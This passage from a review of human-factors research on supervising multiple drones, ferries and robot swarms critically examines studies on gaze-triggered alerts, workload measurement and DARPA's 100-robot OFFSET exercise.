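Jei and colleagues think the aid may help people most once they have some experience with the task. A simpler explanation is that practice and the aid both helped, by similar amounts. Suppose each adds 8 points. People who get the aid on the second mission score 16 points higher on that mission than on the first. People who get it on the first mission lose 8 points when it is taken away but gain 8 from practice, so their two scores are equal. Averaged across both groups, the aid still adds 8 points.

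On this reading, the order effect does not count against the aid. But the calculation works only if people learn as much from a first mission with the aid as from one without it, and the experiment cannot show whether they do. Comparing only the first missions would remove practice effects but leave about 12 people in each group. Jei and colleagues do not report a test of that comparison, but they recommend a new experiment in which each person uses only one version.

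There is little evidence that the aid sped up decisions after interruptions. For complex decisions, the median time was 7 seconds with the aid and 11 without it. For simple ones it was 5 seconds with the aid and 4 without. Neither difference was significant.

The gaze results are hard to interpret. With the aid, participants spent a median of 13 seconds looking at the convoy's health bar, compared with 19 seconds without it, and their fixations on the bar were shorter. Jei and colleagues suggest that the convoy was attacked or held up more without the aid, which gave people more reason to check its health. If so, better performance changed where people looked, rather than the reverse. The paper made 16 such comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance even if the aid had no effect on gaze. The abstract says that longer and more frequent fixations went with worse performance,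 but the results section only compares gaze with and without the aid.

The experiment had no workload questionnaire. Pupil size hardly differed between the two conditions, so it provides no evidence that the aid made the work easier or harder.

In interviews, all participants were positive about the experiment. One felt more secure and aware because of the messages. Another described checking on the map where a drone had been lost, then deciding whether the area was important enough to send a replacement. A third said they might have reassigned drones a little late without the messages.

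88% of participants reported not noticing the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as evidence that the aid was unobtrusive, and suggest that information may have influenced people without their being aware of it. The result is odd, because the messages and blinking red boxes were meant to attract attention. Perhaps people read the messages but took them for a normal part of the display, which would fit the paper's statement that most did not attribute differences between the missions to the aid. Or perhaps few cues appeared. The paper doesn't report how many cues there were or how often people looked at one after it appeared, which would help explain how the aid worked. The lack of complaints also means less if most people did not notice the cues.

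Like the study by Breslow and colleagues, the experiment compared gaze-triggered cues with no cues. A message that always appeared when a drone was lost might have helped just as much.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive ground control system of multiple-UAV operators in a simulated environment*, tested broader help with 30 volunteers, adding four functions to a ground station that used the operator's gaze and the state of the drones. Pupil size and a gaze measure changed significantly in the direction that the researchers associated with lower workload, and the volunteers liked the system. *Eyes on the Mission* found better performance without a change in pupil size, so the two studies don't confirm each other on workload. Lim and colleagues' result also depends more on how pupil size is interpreted, because an adaptive display can change in brightness, which affects pupil size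 too. Because the four functions were tested together, it is difficult to tell which of them helped, or whether that one needed an eye tracker.

### False alarms

Missed events are rare compared with events that operators notice, so even an accurate aid can produce mostly unnecessary alerts. Suppose an operator faces 200 important changes in a shift and misses ten. An aid that detects 90% of the missed changes and wrongly flags 10% of the noticed ones gives nine useful alerts and 19 unnecessary ones. Russo and colleagues reviewed a study in which Schwerd and Schulte used gaze to predict whether 15 people would answer awareness questions correctly. The predictions were 83.9% accurate but included many false positives.

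An unnecessary alert of this kind still points to a real event, so the operator can glance at it, recognise it and move on. This is much less harmful than the random cues in the first RESCHU experiment, which usually pointed at hazards unrelated to the danger. But it still interrupts the operator, and people who get two unnecessary alerts for every useful one may start to ignore them all.

Raising the alert threshold would reduce the number of alerts but delay them, and late cues seem easier to miss. Designers could also give the software more information about what the operator knows. The aid in *Eyes on the Mission* tracked gaze only on the main map, although another screen also showed the drones' status. A commander who had just read about a lost drone on that screen could still get a message about it.

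### Looking without noticing

A gaze-triggered aid can also fail to alert the operator when an alert is needed. In Sarter's experiment, nine of the 16 pilots who did not correct the autopilot's mode had looked at the indicator that showed it. An aid designed on the assumption that every look means awareness would not have warned those nine.

In RESCHU, once people had looked at an aircraft in danger, they resolved the problem about 94% of the time with either kind of accurate cue. A line on the map showed that the aircraft would cross the hazard, so there was little to misunderstand. An autopilot mode, by contrast, is a short label whose consequences the pilot has to work out. This suggests that gaze is a better sign of awareness on displays that make a problem obvious, and a poor one on displays that need interpretation, where operators may need help most.

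Gartenberg and colleagues also kept each cue flashing until the operator removed the danger or the aircraft suffered damage, so looking alone did not stop it. Other systems could use the same rule wherever the software can tell that the operator has solved the problem. If the right response may be to do nothing, as when a drone is lost over an unimportant area, the software would need some other confirmation, such as a click.

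### Dependence on the aid

Operators may look around less if they learn that the display will show them what they have missed. Gartenberg and colleagues limited this risk by having the software point out a hazard and leave the decision to the operator, because earlier research had linked higher levels of automation with complacency and reduced awareness. This keeps operators involved in decisions but does not ensure that they keep searching for hazards themselves.

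In a study by Foroughi and colleagues, also in the review, 73 students monitored a nearly perfect automated system. When it raised a false alarm, 67% identified the error, but when it missed something and gave no alert, only 34% did. Operators could likewise overlook the misses of an aid that was almost always right.

Neither the RESCHU experiments nor the study in *Eyes on the Mission* lasted long enough to measure dependence on the aid. Participants who lost the aid after their first convoy mission did not perform worse in the second, but practice may have hidden a decline. Researchers could test for dependence by having people use an aid for several weeks and then switching it off without warning in a simulator.

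### Privacy and calibration

An eye tracker that records where operators look could also show an employer which operators seem tired or spent ten minutes looking away from the screens. Niu and colleagues, another team in the review, proposed using eye movements to monitor drone operators for fatigue and overload. There may be good safety reasons for such monitoring, but staff who accept a tool that points out missed hazards have not necessarily agreed to be monitored in this way.

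The alert needs little of this information. To decide whether to show a message after three seconds, the software only has to detect whether the operator looked at a certain area during that time, and it can then delete the data. An operator could reasonably insist on deletion, although it would make accidents harder to investigate because nobody could check why an alert had failed to appear.

The tracker also has to work for every operator. Gartenberg and colleagues excluded ten of their 81 students because of poor tracking, and lost four more to recording faults. Jei and colleagues had to discard two people's aided missions because they could not calibrate the tracker properly, even though they recalibrated before every mission. In a workplace, such people would still need warnings. Tracking may also get worse during a shift as people slouch, lean forward or put on glasses.

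The software could remedy this by checking signal quality and returning to immediate alerts when the eye tracker loses the operator's eyes. Nothing in the second RESCHU experiment suggests that this would increase damage, though the operator would probably see more alerts.

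## Experiments that change the number of vehicles or the pace of work

An operator who goes from supervising one vehicle to three usually has more to watch, more decisions to make and less time for each one. A company deciding on fleet size needs to know which of these changes causes problems, because it may be able to fix them without removing vehicles. Experimenters can find out by changing one factor at a time, but they often change several together.

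### One ferry or three

Most control centres for remotely supervised ships still assign one operator to one vessel. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) say they know of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions. The controlled evidence they cite is a simulator experiment that Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) report in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*.

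According to the dataset that Veitch (2023) published, 32 expert navigators and video-game players supervised autonomous ferries from a control centre on land. Each participant dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take control.

Veitch and colleagues varied five things: the participant's background (navigator or gamer), the length of passive monitoring (5 or 30 minutes), the number of vessels (one or three), the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds) and whether the participant had a decision support system. Performance was worse with three vessels, with 20 seconds and without decision support. Monitoring time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, and neither group did better overall. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but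 not their size.

The experiment varied five conditions with two options each, giving 32 combinations, and had 32 participants. This design uses every participant in every comparison. If the split was even, 16 people with one ferry were compared with 16 who had three, and the other four conditions were balanced across the two groups. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation and would often miss smaller ones. The lack of a difference between navigators and gamers therefore doesn't show that a ferry company could hire either.

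Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) released an earlier version of the paper under the same title. It reported an advantage for gamers in combination with fleet size and decision support, and an effect of monitoring time in combination with time pressure. Such combined effects are based on comparisons of smaller groups. For instance, a test of whether three ferries are a bigger problem when time is short would have about eight people in each of the four combinations. The separate effects of fleet size, available time and decision support are safer findings because they appear in both versions.

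Every participant had two events to deal with, however many ferries they supervised. The extra ferries made performance worse even though they added no interventions. They also gave participants more to watch and more to sort through when something went wrong.

Twenty seconds may be too little time for an operator to take over even one ship. Christensen and colleagues cite early results from highly automated inland vessels, where a takeover can be expected to take longer than that even in simplified scenarios. On conventional merchant ships, surveys suggest that responding and regaining awareness can take minutes, including the walk to the controls. To give the operator more time, Christensen and colleagues propose using an AI model that interprets camera images. When the ship meets something its software was not designed for, the model picks a cautious manoeuvre, or keeps the ship where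 it is, until the operator takes over. They tested this with a single vessel, so it is still only a step towards supervising several.

### A swarm that grows and shrinks

The ferry operators had the same number of vessels throughout, but a real fleet can change size during a shift as robots fail, join or leave for another job. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues studied such changes with 34 people online in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and afterwards participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

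In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each clip with clips that showed the same number of drones and followed a clip with that same number. For example, they compared a 12-drone clip that followed a 14-drone clip with a 12-drone clip that followed another 12-drone clip.

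Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy. Workload ratings tended to be the same or lower after a small increase, and the same or higher after a small decrease. Hunt and colleagues conclude that a gradual increase "eases in" the operator, while after a gradual decrease some of the workload from the larger swarm carries over.

The lingering effect may come from how people give ratings rather than from what they experience. Someone who has just rated 14 drones a 5 may start from that answer and rate 12 drones a 5 as well, even though they would have chosen 4 after another clip with 12. The same habit would make ratings too low after an increase. It would also explain why the effect disappeared after changes of eight or more drones, because the difference would be too obvious for people to repeat their last answer.

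Hunt and colleagues propose instead that a large change shocks operators and resets their workload. But they had predicted that larger changes would move the ratings further from the baseline, and the ratings moved closer to it. They count the prediction as supported anyway. The reset is a new hypothesis that needs to be tested with new data.

Accuracy is better evidence of an effect, because it does not depend on how people use a rating scale. The second study included six changes of eight drones, and accuracy was lower after every increase and higher after every decrease. If the six results were independent, all of them would be in the expected direction by chance only once in 64 times. They are not entirely independent, because some share a baseline, and the paper reports no significance tests. The result for each kind of change is also based on 54 answers (three from each of 18 people),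 so the standard error would be about 7 percentage points if about half the answers were right.

Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add drones a few at a time and, where possible, to remove many at once. The accuracy results give some support for avoiding large increases. But they also point out that software could often flag a missing drone automatically, and that operators would spend more of their time giving drones tasks and solving new problems, neither of which the experiment included.

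### Workload history

Workload history is the effect of earlier load on present performance. The US National Research Council began to examine it in 1988, to prepare the Army for smaller crews and more automation, and found that performance did not recover when a quiet period followed an intense one. In later research, performance after a change in load has improved, worsened or stayed the same, depending on the study and on what the researchers measured.

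Researchers mainly cite two explanations. Demanding work may use up mental resources, which recover when the load drops. Alternatively, people may decide how much effort to put into a task and perform badly when they misjudge how much it requires.

Devlin, Byham and Riggs (2021), in *Does What We See Shape History?*, compared sudden and gradual increases in load. They tested 21 undergraduates and analysed the results of 19. The display, based on a US Air Force control station, showed video feeds from 16 drones. At any time, some feeds were active, and the student had ten seconds to spot a semi-transparent cube in an active feed and click a button. Every 20 seconds, the student also had to route a drone around a no-fly zone, stop a fuel leak or answer a message.

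Each student completed two 15-minute missions, each made up of five cycles. Three to five feeds were active in quiet periods and 13 to 16 in busy ones. In the sudden mission, each cycle had one quiet minute followed by two busy minutes. In the gradual mission, each cycle had 20 quiet seconds, a 40-second rise in active feeds, and two busy minutes. In both missions, the number of active feeds dropped straight back to the quiet level at the end of each cycle.

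The immediate effect of load was large. Students found 90% of targets in quiet periods and 66% in busy ones, and took 2.4 and 3.1 seconds respectively to respond. Workload history showed up in the quiet periods:

| Quiet periods | Gradual mission | Sudden mission |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest early response | 1.98 s (first period) | 1.90 s (second period) |
| Response in the third period | 2.99 s | 2.51 s |
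| Response in the fifth period | 3.06 s | 2.28 s |
| Accuracy | Fell from 99% to 81% | Relatively stable |

The length of the quiet periods could explain why gradual increases appear to do more lasting harm. These periods came before the increase, immediately after two busy minutes, and were three times as long in the sudden mission. If students took 3 seconds to respond during the first 20 seconds after a busy period and 2 seconds once they had recovered, their average would be 3 seconds in a 20-second quiet period and (20 × 3 + 40 × 2)/60, or 2.3 seconds, in a one-minute period. These invented figures are close to the real ones for the fifth period, even though they assume no difference between sudden and gradual increases.

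Devlin and colleagues acknowledge that the quiet periods differed in length. Comparing only the first 20 seconds of each would be a fairer test. If the difference disappeared, the practical lesson would be that an operator may need a break of more than 20 seconds after a busy spell before taking on something new.

They also used the students' eye movements to look for a cause. Their measure, coefficient K, compares how long each fixation lasts with how far the eye then jumps:

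K = (fixation duration − average duration) / SD of durations − (next jump − average jump) / SD of jumps

SD is the standard deviation. If a fixation is one SD longer than average and the next jump is half an SD shorter than average, K is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Positive values indicate focal attention, with long fixations and short jumps, as when someone examines details, while negative values indicate ambient attention, with short fixations and long jumps, as when someone surveys the whole display.

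On average, attention was slightly ambient in quiet periods (K = −0.08) and slightly focal in busy ones (K = 0.05). But in the second quiet period of the gradual mission, K rose to 0.15 and accuracy dropped from 99% to 86%. Devlin and colleagues suggest that students who concentrated too narrowly in a quiet period adopted a poor strategy that had lasting effects. This explanation relies heavily on one period, and K was back to −0.13 in the next one, where responses were slower still.

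Moacdieh, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Workload and Workload Transitions on Attention Allocation*, found no significant overall difference in performance or attention between sudden and gradual increases in workload. But Devlin and colleagues found slower responses in the gradual mission (2.8 seconds against 2.6). Their analysis gave a 20-second quiet period as much weight as a two-minute busy one, which may be part of the reason. The two papers should not count as independent results, because their participants were probably the same students. The number of participants, their average age and the ethics approval all match.

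Moacdieh and colleagues also had the students work at constant low and constant high load. Both kinds of increase in load changed how the students divided their attention between the main task and the others. When the load varied, their gaze was less evenly spread and they handled the combination of tasks better. A varying load can therefore help people handle several tasks together, even if their performance suffers in other ways during quiet periods.

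The later experiment with student naval aviators used the same display and increased the number of active feeds at three different speeds. In the slowest version, one more feed became active every ten seconds. Devlin and colleagues analysed 95 missions from 40 of the 60 participants, after excluding poor gaze records and some early missions by people who had done badly in training. The link between widely spread gaze and lower accuracy held at every speed, with accuracy 4 to 6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in spread.

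The paper says that gaze "predicts" performance, but each person's gaze spread was calculated once, over the same 15 minutes as their performance. Gaze spread therefore distinguished people who did better from those who did worse, but this does not show that a system could use the first five minutes of gaze to warn of trouble in the next five.

### Measuring the same people in several ways

*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a wildfire experiment that used eye tracking as one of five measures. Five aerospace students searched for fires with simulated drones in a mission of three ten-minute phases. Each new phase added drones and enlarged the search area. The students began with three drones and ended with more than six. They also had to keep each drone fuelled, in contact and accurately located.

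Planke and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity and calculated the ratio of slow theta waves towards the front of the head to faster alpha waves at the back, which tends to rise with mental effort. The eye tracker measured how unpredictably the students' gaze moved between drones. A task index gave each drone up to six points for neglected maintenance, such as low fuel or a poor radio link. The software also counted mouse clicks, and after the mission the students rated their workload and situation awareness in each phase.

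All the measures showed that the first phase was the easiest. Average workload ratings rose from 2.9 to 5.9 and then 7.8, while awareness ratings fell from 9.6 to 6.2 and then 4.0. The measures agreed less well on the later phases and on changes from moment to moment:

| Measure | Separated the second and third phases? | Average correlation with the task index |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating | Yes | Too few ratings to calculate |
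| Task index | Yes | Not applicable |
| Brain activity | Yes | 0.63 |
| Unpredictability of gaze | No | 0.65 |
| Mouse clicks | No | 0.21 |

Planke and colleagues suggest that clicks stopped rising because the students were already working as fast as they could. Another possible reason is that many students switched from controlling drones individually to commanding teams as the fleet grew, since one command to a team can replace several clicks. Fewer clicks may therefore mean that a student has fallen behind or has found a better way to work.

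Combining brain activity and gaze raised the average correlation with the task index to 0.73. For three of the five students, the combination correlated more strongly than either measure alone. For the other two, it did slightly worse than the better single measure. The combined correlation for one student was only 0.48. Using both measures also had a practical advantage, because brain activity was still available when one student moved out of the eye tracker's range.

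The correlations probably exaggerate how well the sensors followed the students' workload from moment to moment. Brain activity, gaze and neglected tasks all increased over the half hour, and any two measures that increase together will correlate, even if their short-term changes are unrelated. In the paper's plot for one student, brain activity and gaze each followed the task index at times when the other did not. Correlations within a single phase would be a stricter test. The task index also rises almost automatically with fleet size, because its maximum is 18 points for three drones and 36 for six.

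Every student did the phases in the same order, so fatigue or a drifting sensor could look like the effect of more drones. There is some sign of this in the rest after the mission, when brain activity stayed at about the level of the second phase and well above that of the rest beforehand. Planke and colleagues think they may not have enforced the rest strictly enough. Workload history could also explain the result, in which case the sensor was partly measuring work the student had already finished.

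The statistical tests add to the uncertainty because they treat the 15 averages from the three phases as though they came from 15 people, when five students each supplied three. This is the same mistake as counting gaze samples as people, on a smaller scale. The increase in workload is believable because very different measures show it, but the p-values make it look more precise than data from five students can justify.

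Watching the students produced some of the most useful findings. Those who kept controlling drones one by one said they did not trust the automation. Others sometimes failed to help a drone that needed them because they were busy with something else, had overlooked it or assumed that the software would handle the problem. Each of these reasons calls for a different change to the system, but more sensors would not distinguish between them.

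Planke and colleagues say that the mission became exponentially more complex with the number of drones, mainly because of interactions between them. If the interactions are between pairs of drones, their number grows steeply but not exponentially. Three drones form 3 pairs, six form 15 and nine form 36. The team commands were meant to spare students some of the work of coordinating the drones.

### One vehicle at a time

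In the Cranfield comparison of a self-driving car with a drone, participants monitored only one vehicle at a time, and the other cars or drones were hazards. The experiment therefore cannot show how workload changes when someone supervises a second vehicle.

The study by Wang and colleagues shows that workload can change when the number of vehicles stays the same. With screens alone, the average workload rating was 4.7 for the car and 5.4 for the drone, while the awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. Hazards could come from eight positions around the car, all at the same height, and from 14 positions around the drone, at three heights.

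Other differences between the car and drone conditions may have affected the ratings. The drone hovered while the hazards approached, its camera views were different, and the experimenters did not systematically balance which vehicle people started with. Participants had as long as they liked to answer, so a shorter deadline cannot explain the higher ratings. They reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order, but the paper analyses only the ratings, so it is unclear whether people made more mistakes with the drone or only found it harder.

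### The number of vehicles or the number of decisions

The experiments differ in whether extra vehicles brought extra decisions:

| Experiment | Vehicles supervised | Demands on the operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferries | One or three | Two critical events for everyone | Worse performance with three |
| Students' drone feeds | 16 on the display | Three to five or 13 to 16 active feeds | 90% or 66% of targets found |
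| Wildfire | Three, rising to more than six | Rose with the fleet | Workload rose |
| Car and drone | One | Up to three hazards in both cases | Higher workload with the drone |

The experiment with drone feeds is the clearest evidence that the number of decisions matters. Students had all 16 drones in quiet periods too, but could ignore most of them. Similarly, Cummings and Mitchell's operators supervised four aircraft in both sessions, but left problems unnoticed for a larger share of the waiting time when more events required a change of plan.

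Three ferries were harder to supervise than one, so decisions alone don't explain the difficulty. The most likely explanation is that an operator has to check every vehicle that might need help and work out which one is in trouble before acting. Extra vehicles would then add work even if they never needed help. They should add little when the software reliably identifies the vehicle in trouble and describes the problem, and a lot when the operator has to discover both.

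When one person supervises several vehicles, two of them can also need help at the same moment. If each problem takes a minute of the operator's time, the operator is busy 5% of the time whether one ferry has three problems an hour or three ferries have one each. But if the three ferries have their problems at random times, two of them will need help at once in about one hour in ten. If the operator has only 20 seconds to act, the second ferry would often get help too late.

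An experiment could separate these effects by giving people one or three ferries with the same total number of problems, which would overlap in only some sessions. Half the participants would get an alert that immediately opened the right ferry's view. If, with that alert and no overlaps, three ferries were still harder to supervise than one, the number of vehicles would matter for some other reason, perhaps because people keep worrying about the ferries they cannot see. A swarm of 100 robots or a fleet of 96 delivery drones may be easier to supervise than three ferries, depending on how often each vehicle needs a decision and how long that decision can wait.

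## One commander and a swarm of 100 robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent four years testing whether a small infantry unit could use up to 250 robots in a city. Its programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), held its last field exercise at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in November 2021. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team, and together they fielded more than 300 robots, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

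In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the operators of Raytheon's swarm, called swarm commanders. They answer the title's question "Yes!", based on two commanders who had both helped develop the system. The researchers also belonged to the team that built it.

The site was a mock town about 305 metres across, with trees, power lines and about 45 buildings. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the Northrop team's paper, reports 1,901 printed tags that stood for people, bombs, clues and other things to find. Some tags had transmitters that could disable a passing robot. The swarm had to scout the town, locate a high-value target and secure it. Raytheon's robots were small wheeled rovers and several kinds of drone, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. A drone's battery lasted 10 to 20 minutes, while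 a shift could last three and a half hours.

### Choosing a play

The commander worked in a cinder-block building with no view of the robots. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and see into. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023) describe in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* how the commander used the headset to give orders to groups of robots. The team called these orders "tactics", a narrower version of what other researchers call "plays". In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play, adjusts it to the conditions and leaves the players to carry it out.

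The commander could order a building inspection with as few as two clicks, one to choose the building and one to send the order. The software then picked four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The drones planned their own routes and could call for a replacement when their batteries ran low. Before each mission, the team also wrote a plan that combined many plays, and the commander released it in stages.

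The commander had far fewer orders to give because each one served several robots. Walker and colleagues report an average of 147 tactics per shift in the final exercise, or one every 49 seconds if a shift lasts two hours. Sending each of 100 robots its own order every 15 minutes would take one order every nine seconds.

Plays worked best early in a mission. Later, as communications and automation failed, commanders often had to pick out a few robots and handle them one by one. Some tags also required a robot to stop close enough to act on the tag but not so close that the tag disabled it.

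### How the algorithm estimates workload

Adams and colleagues estimated workload with an algorithm that Adams had helped to develop in earlier laboratory research. It divides workload into five components: cognitive, physical, auditory, speech and visual. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table recorded noise. The calculation goes as follows:

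1. Take the last 30 seconds of each signal and calculate its average, its variability and how it is changing.
2. Feed these figures into a separate neural network for each component.
3. Add up the components, using a typical value for any that the sensors did not capture.
4. Divide the sum by 70.4, the highest value in a model of an earlier laboratory task, and multiply by 100.

The algorithm produces a new estimate every five seconds. It classifies 25 or below as underload and 60 or above as overload.

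The networks came from a laboratory experiment in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. Researchers had trained the algorithm to match the output of IMPRINT Pro, a task-modelling program. The modeller enters the start and end of each task and a value for each component of its workload, such as 4.0 on the speech scale for a conversation. The algorithm therefore learned to reproduce values that a modeller had assigned. Nobody had measured the point at which a swarm commander starts to make mistakes.

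The threshold of 60 also comes from IMPRINT Pro, which treats 60 as overload. The algorithm's developers also calculated a threshold of 60 from their own results, but this is weak support because they had trained the algorithm on IMPRINT Pro's numbers. Better evidence that the algorithm's estimates are useful is that people in the laboratory performed better when a system used the estimates to adjust how much help it gave.

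Several inputs to the workload estimates were missing at Fort Campbell. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the visual component was a constant from the one-aircraft model, although the commander's job depended heavily on vision. The speech component was also a constant in several shifts. The noise meter kept failing and gave good readings in only five shifts, for 22% of the data points in those shifts. Adams and colleagues filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Both the auditory and the cognitive estimates depend on the noise level.

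These constants may also explain why no estimate reached the underload range. In the last shift, one commander spent long periods waiting, yet the estimates stayed above 30.

### Thirty-one minutes above the threshold

The team worked 20 shifts, and Adams and colleagues collected sensor data in 12. Because of rain, four of those 12 shifts were held in a hotel conference room, where the commanders supervised only simulated robots. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were at 60 or above, which amounts to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates rather than by all estimates.) Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts.

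The percentage of estimates counted as overload depends heavily on the threshold. A bell curve with the same average and spread as the estimates puts about 3% of them above 60, which matches the data, but about 12% above 55 and less than 1% above 65. Without evidence that performance suffers at 60 in particular, the threshold could easily have been set elsewhere, which would have made the 3% figure much larger or smaller.

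Overload did not simply increase with the number of robots:

| Shift | Robots available | Estimates at 60 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 (hotel) | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | Up to 93 physical, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Varied because of failures | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders) | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0% |

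The busiest shift by this measure involved 26 simulated robots, and the commander did not have to deal with weather, batteries or crashes. The paper does not explain why the shift was so demanding. Missing sensor data and differences between the two commanders make the shifts hard to compare, but the table gives no reason to think that one person becomes overloaded at 100 robots.

The commander's activity seems to have mattered more. On 16 November, distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. When many robots launch together, they block one another's routes. The commander would normally have let them resolve this themselves, but stepped in early with new orders. During the visit, 16% of estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards. The highest estimate of the exercise, 70.2, came seven minutes into the shift,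 as the commander tried to work out which robots were still blocked and whether those flying home had finished their task or been disabled.

The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and began after most of the visitors had left. The commander was again taking stock, this time of which robots were active or disabled and which drones needed new batteries.

The longest, at 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day. The radio network had failed repeatedly, and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated robots while the commander composed orders that would not go through. An hour later, drones began to fall in strong wind. The commander had just spent several minutes without position data, and workload rose again as the commander tried to call the drones back.

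Adams says in her interview that workload rose while a commander prepared a play and dropped once the commander sent it. She says launching a ready-made plan hardly changed workload. Her account and the failures suggest that a team could reduce overload more by showing the robots' status clearly and automating their recovery than by using fewer robots.

### What the commanders reported

About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate each component of workload, as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. Adams and colleagues converted the answers to a scale of 100 and weighted the components by how much each commander thought they mattered. The average workload rating was 33, and the algorithm's average was 47. The gap means little because the two scales have different origins, and it matters more whether the ratings and the algorithm's estimates rose and fell together.

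The paper lists both figures for three shifts, with 33 pairs in all. The correlations calculated from those pairs are −0.57 on 16 November, 0.49 on 17 November and 0.11 on 18 November. These values are rough because each shift has only 10 to 13 pairs, but they do not show consistent agreement. At 10:43 on 16 November, as that day's longest overload began, the commander's rating was 39, the second lowest of the shift.

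Stress may account for part of the disagreement. The physical component relies on heart rate and breathing, which also increase when people are nervous. On the day of the visit, the commander rated stress at 83.5 out of 100 for the first 20 minutes. Some estimates of physical workload that day were above 60, even though the commander was moving far too little to explain them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Some of the measured overload may therefore have been nervousness, and the constant used for visual workload could have hidden overload at other times.

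The ratings also have gaps. On 17 November the experimenter was distracted and missed the rating due at 12:40, so there are no ratings between 12:34 and 12:50, a period that includes the longest overload. Questions asked at intervals are easiest to miss when everyone is busy, which is when the answers would be most useful.

In interviews after the exercise, one commander said that overload had never affected their performance, though shifts of more than three hours were physically tiring. The other described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose robots. At one point, this commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. At another point, position data arrived at least half a minute late, which the commander called "flying blind". The number of robots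 per person would not reveal either problem.

### Who else was working

One person sent the orders, but many others helped run the swarm. Team members laid out the robots, changed drone batteries during missions and watched for danger. Someone else ran the software that passed orders to the robots. When a tag disabled a drone, the drone flew home and waited until a person could safely walk through the launch area with a device that revived it. A team leader also made some of the decisions, telling the commander which plans and plays to use.

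Although teammates helped, both commanders said that talking to them added to their workload, especially when a teammate switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new action.

Northrop Grumman divided the work more formally. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a "single operator" controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. A separate commander made the plan, a health engineer diagnosed faults, and a field operations officer managed eight or nine support staff. The team settled on these roles over several exercises, based on how much one person could handle. Counting everyone, there were about 14 robots per person. According to the paper, better robots should reduce the need for field staff. This is plausible for battery changes, but it is less clear that one person could also take over planning and fault diagnosis.

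So "one person supervises 100 robots" can mean that one person gives all the orders, or that one person is enough to run the operation. The exercise supports only the first meaning. The second matters more to an employer who wants to save labour, or a regulator who wants to know who will notice a failing drone.

### How many robots at once

The number of robots is also ambiguous. Walker and colleagues report up to 226 robots "under control", but point out that the number carrying out a task matters more. Some of the others were in reserve, and some had faults the commander did not know about.

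On 16 November, the commander deployed 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes and 103 robots over the whole shift, including simulated ones, though not all were active at the same time. The next day, a single commander had more than 100 robots on tasks at once, but all were simulated. The shift with 140 physical robots had two commanders, who divided the town between them. One, who was wearing sensors, thought that sharing the job lowered their workload, while the other, who wasn't, thought it raised theirs.

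C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system. The single-commander shifts that Adams and colleagues measured all had fewer physical robots, so their workload data do not cover this case.

Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but they give no score for each mission. On 17 November, network failures kept nearly all the physical robots on the ground for the first hour and a half. In the final shift, one commander sent five drones to disable a target that required several drones at once, and only one took off. Equipment failures caused these problems, but without a record of outcomes, nobody can tell how well the commanders supervised the robots that did work.

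Oregon State University's summary, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, answers "Absolutely" to the question of whether one person can do this. Adams is more careful in her interview, where she calls the results a first step, not a final solution, and notes that the exercise took place in military airspace. Her account is closer to the evidence, which shows that an expert with a large support team can direct a swarm of roughly this size for hours, with short periods of high estimated workload.

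A stronger test would give newly trained operators the same mission with 25, 50 and 100 robots, keep the support staff constant and score the results. It would include planned failures, because failures produced some of the highest workload at Fort Campbell. Laboratory experiments like the one by Hunt and colleagues can vary swarm size precisely, but their participants only watched the drones and never had to rescue one.

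## Delivery drones: six pilots and up to 96 aircraft

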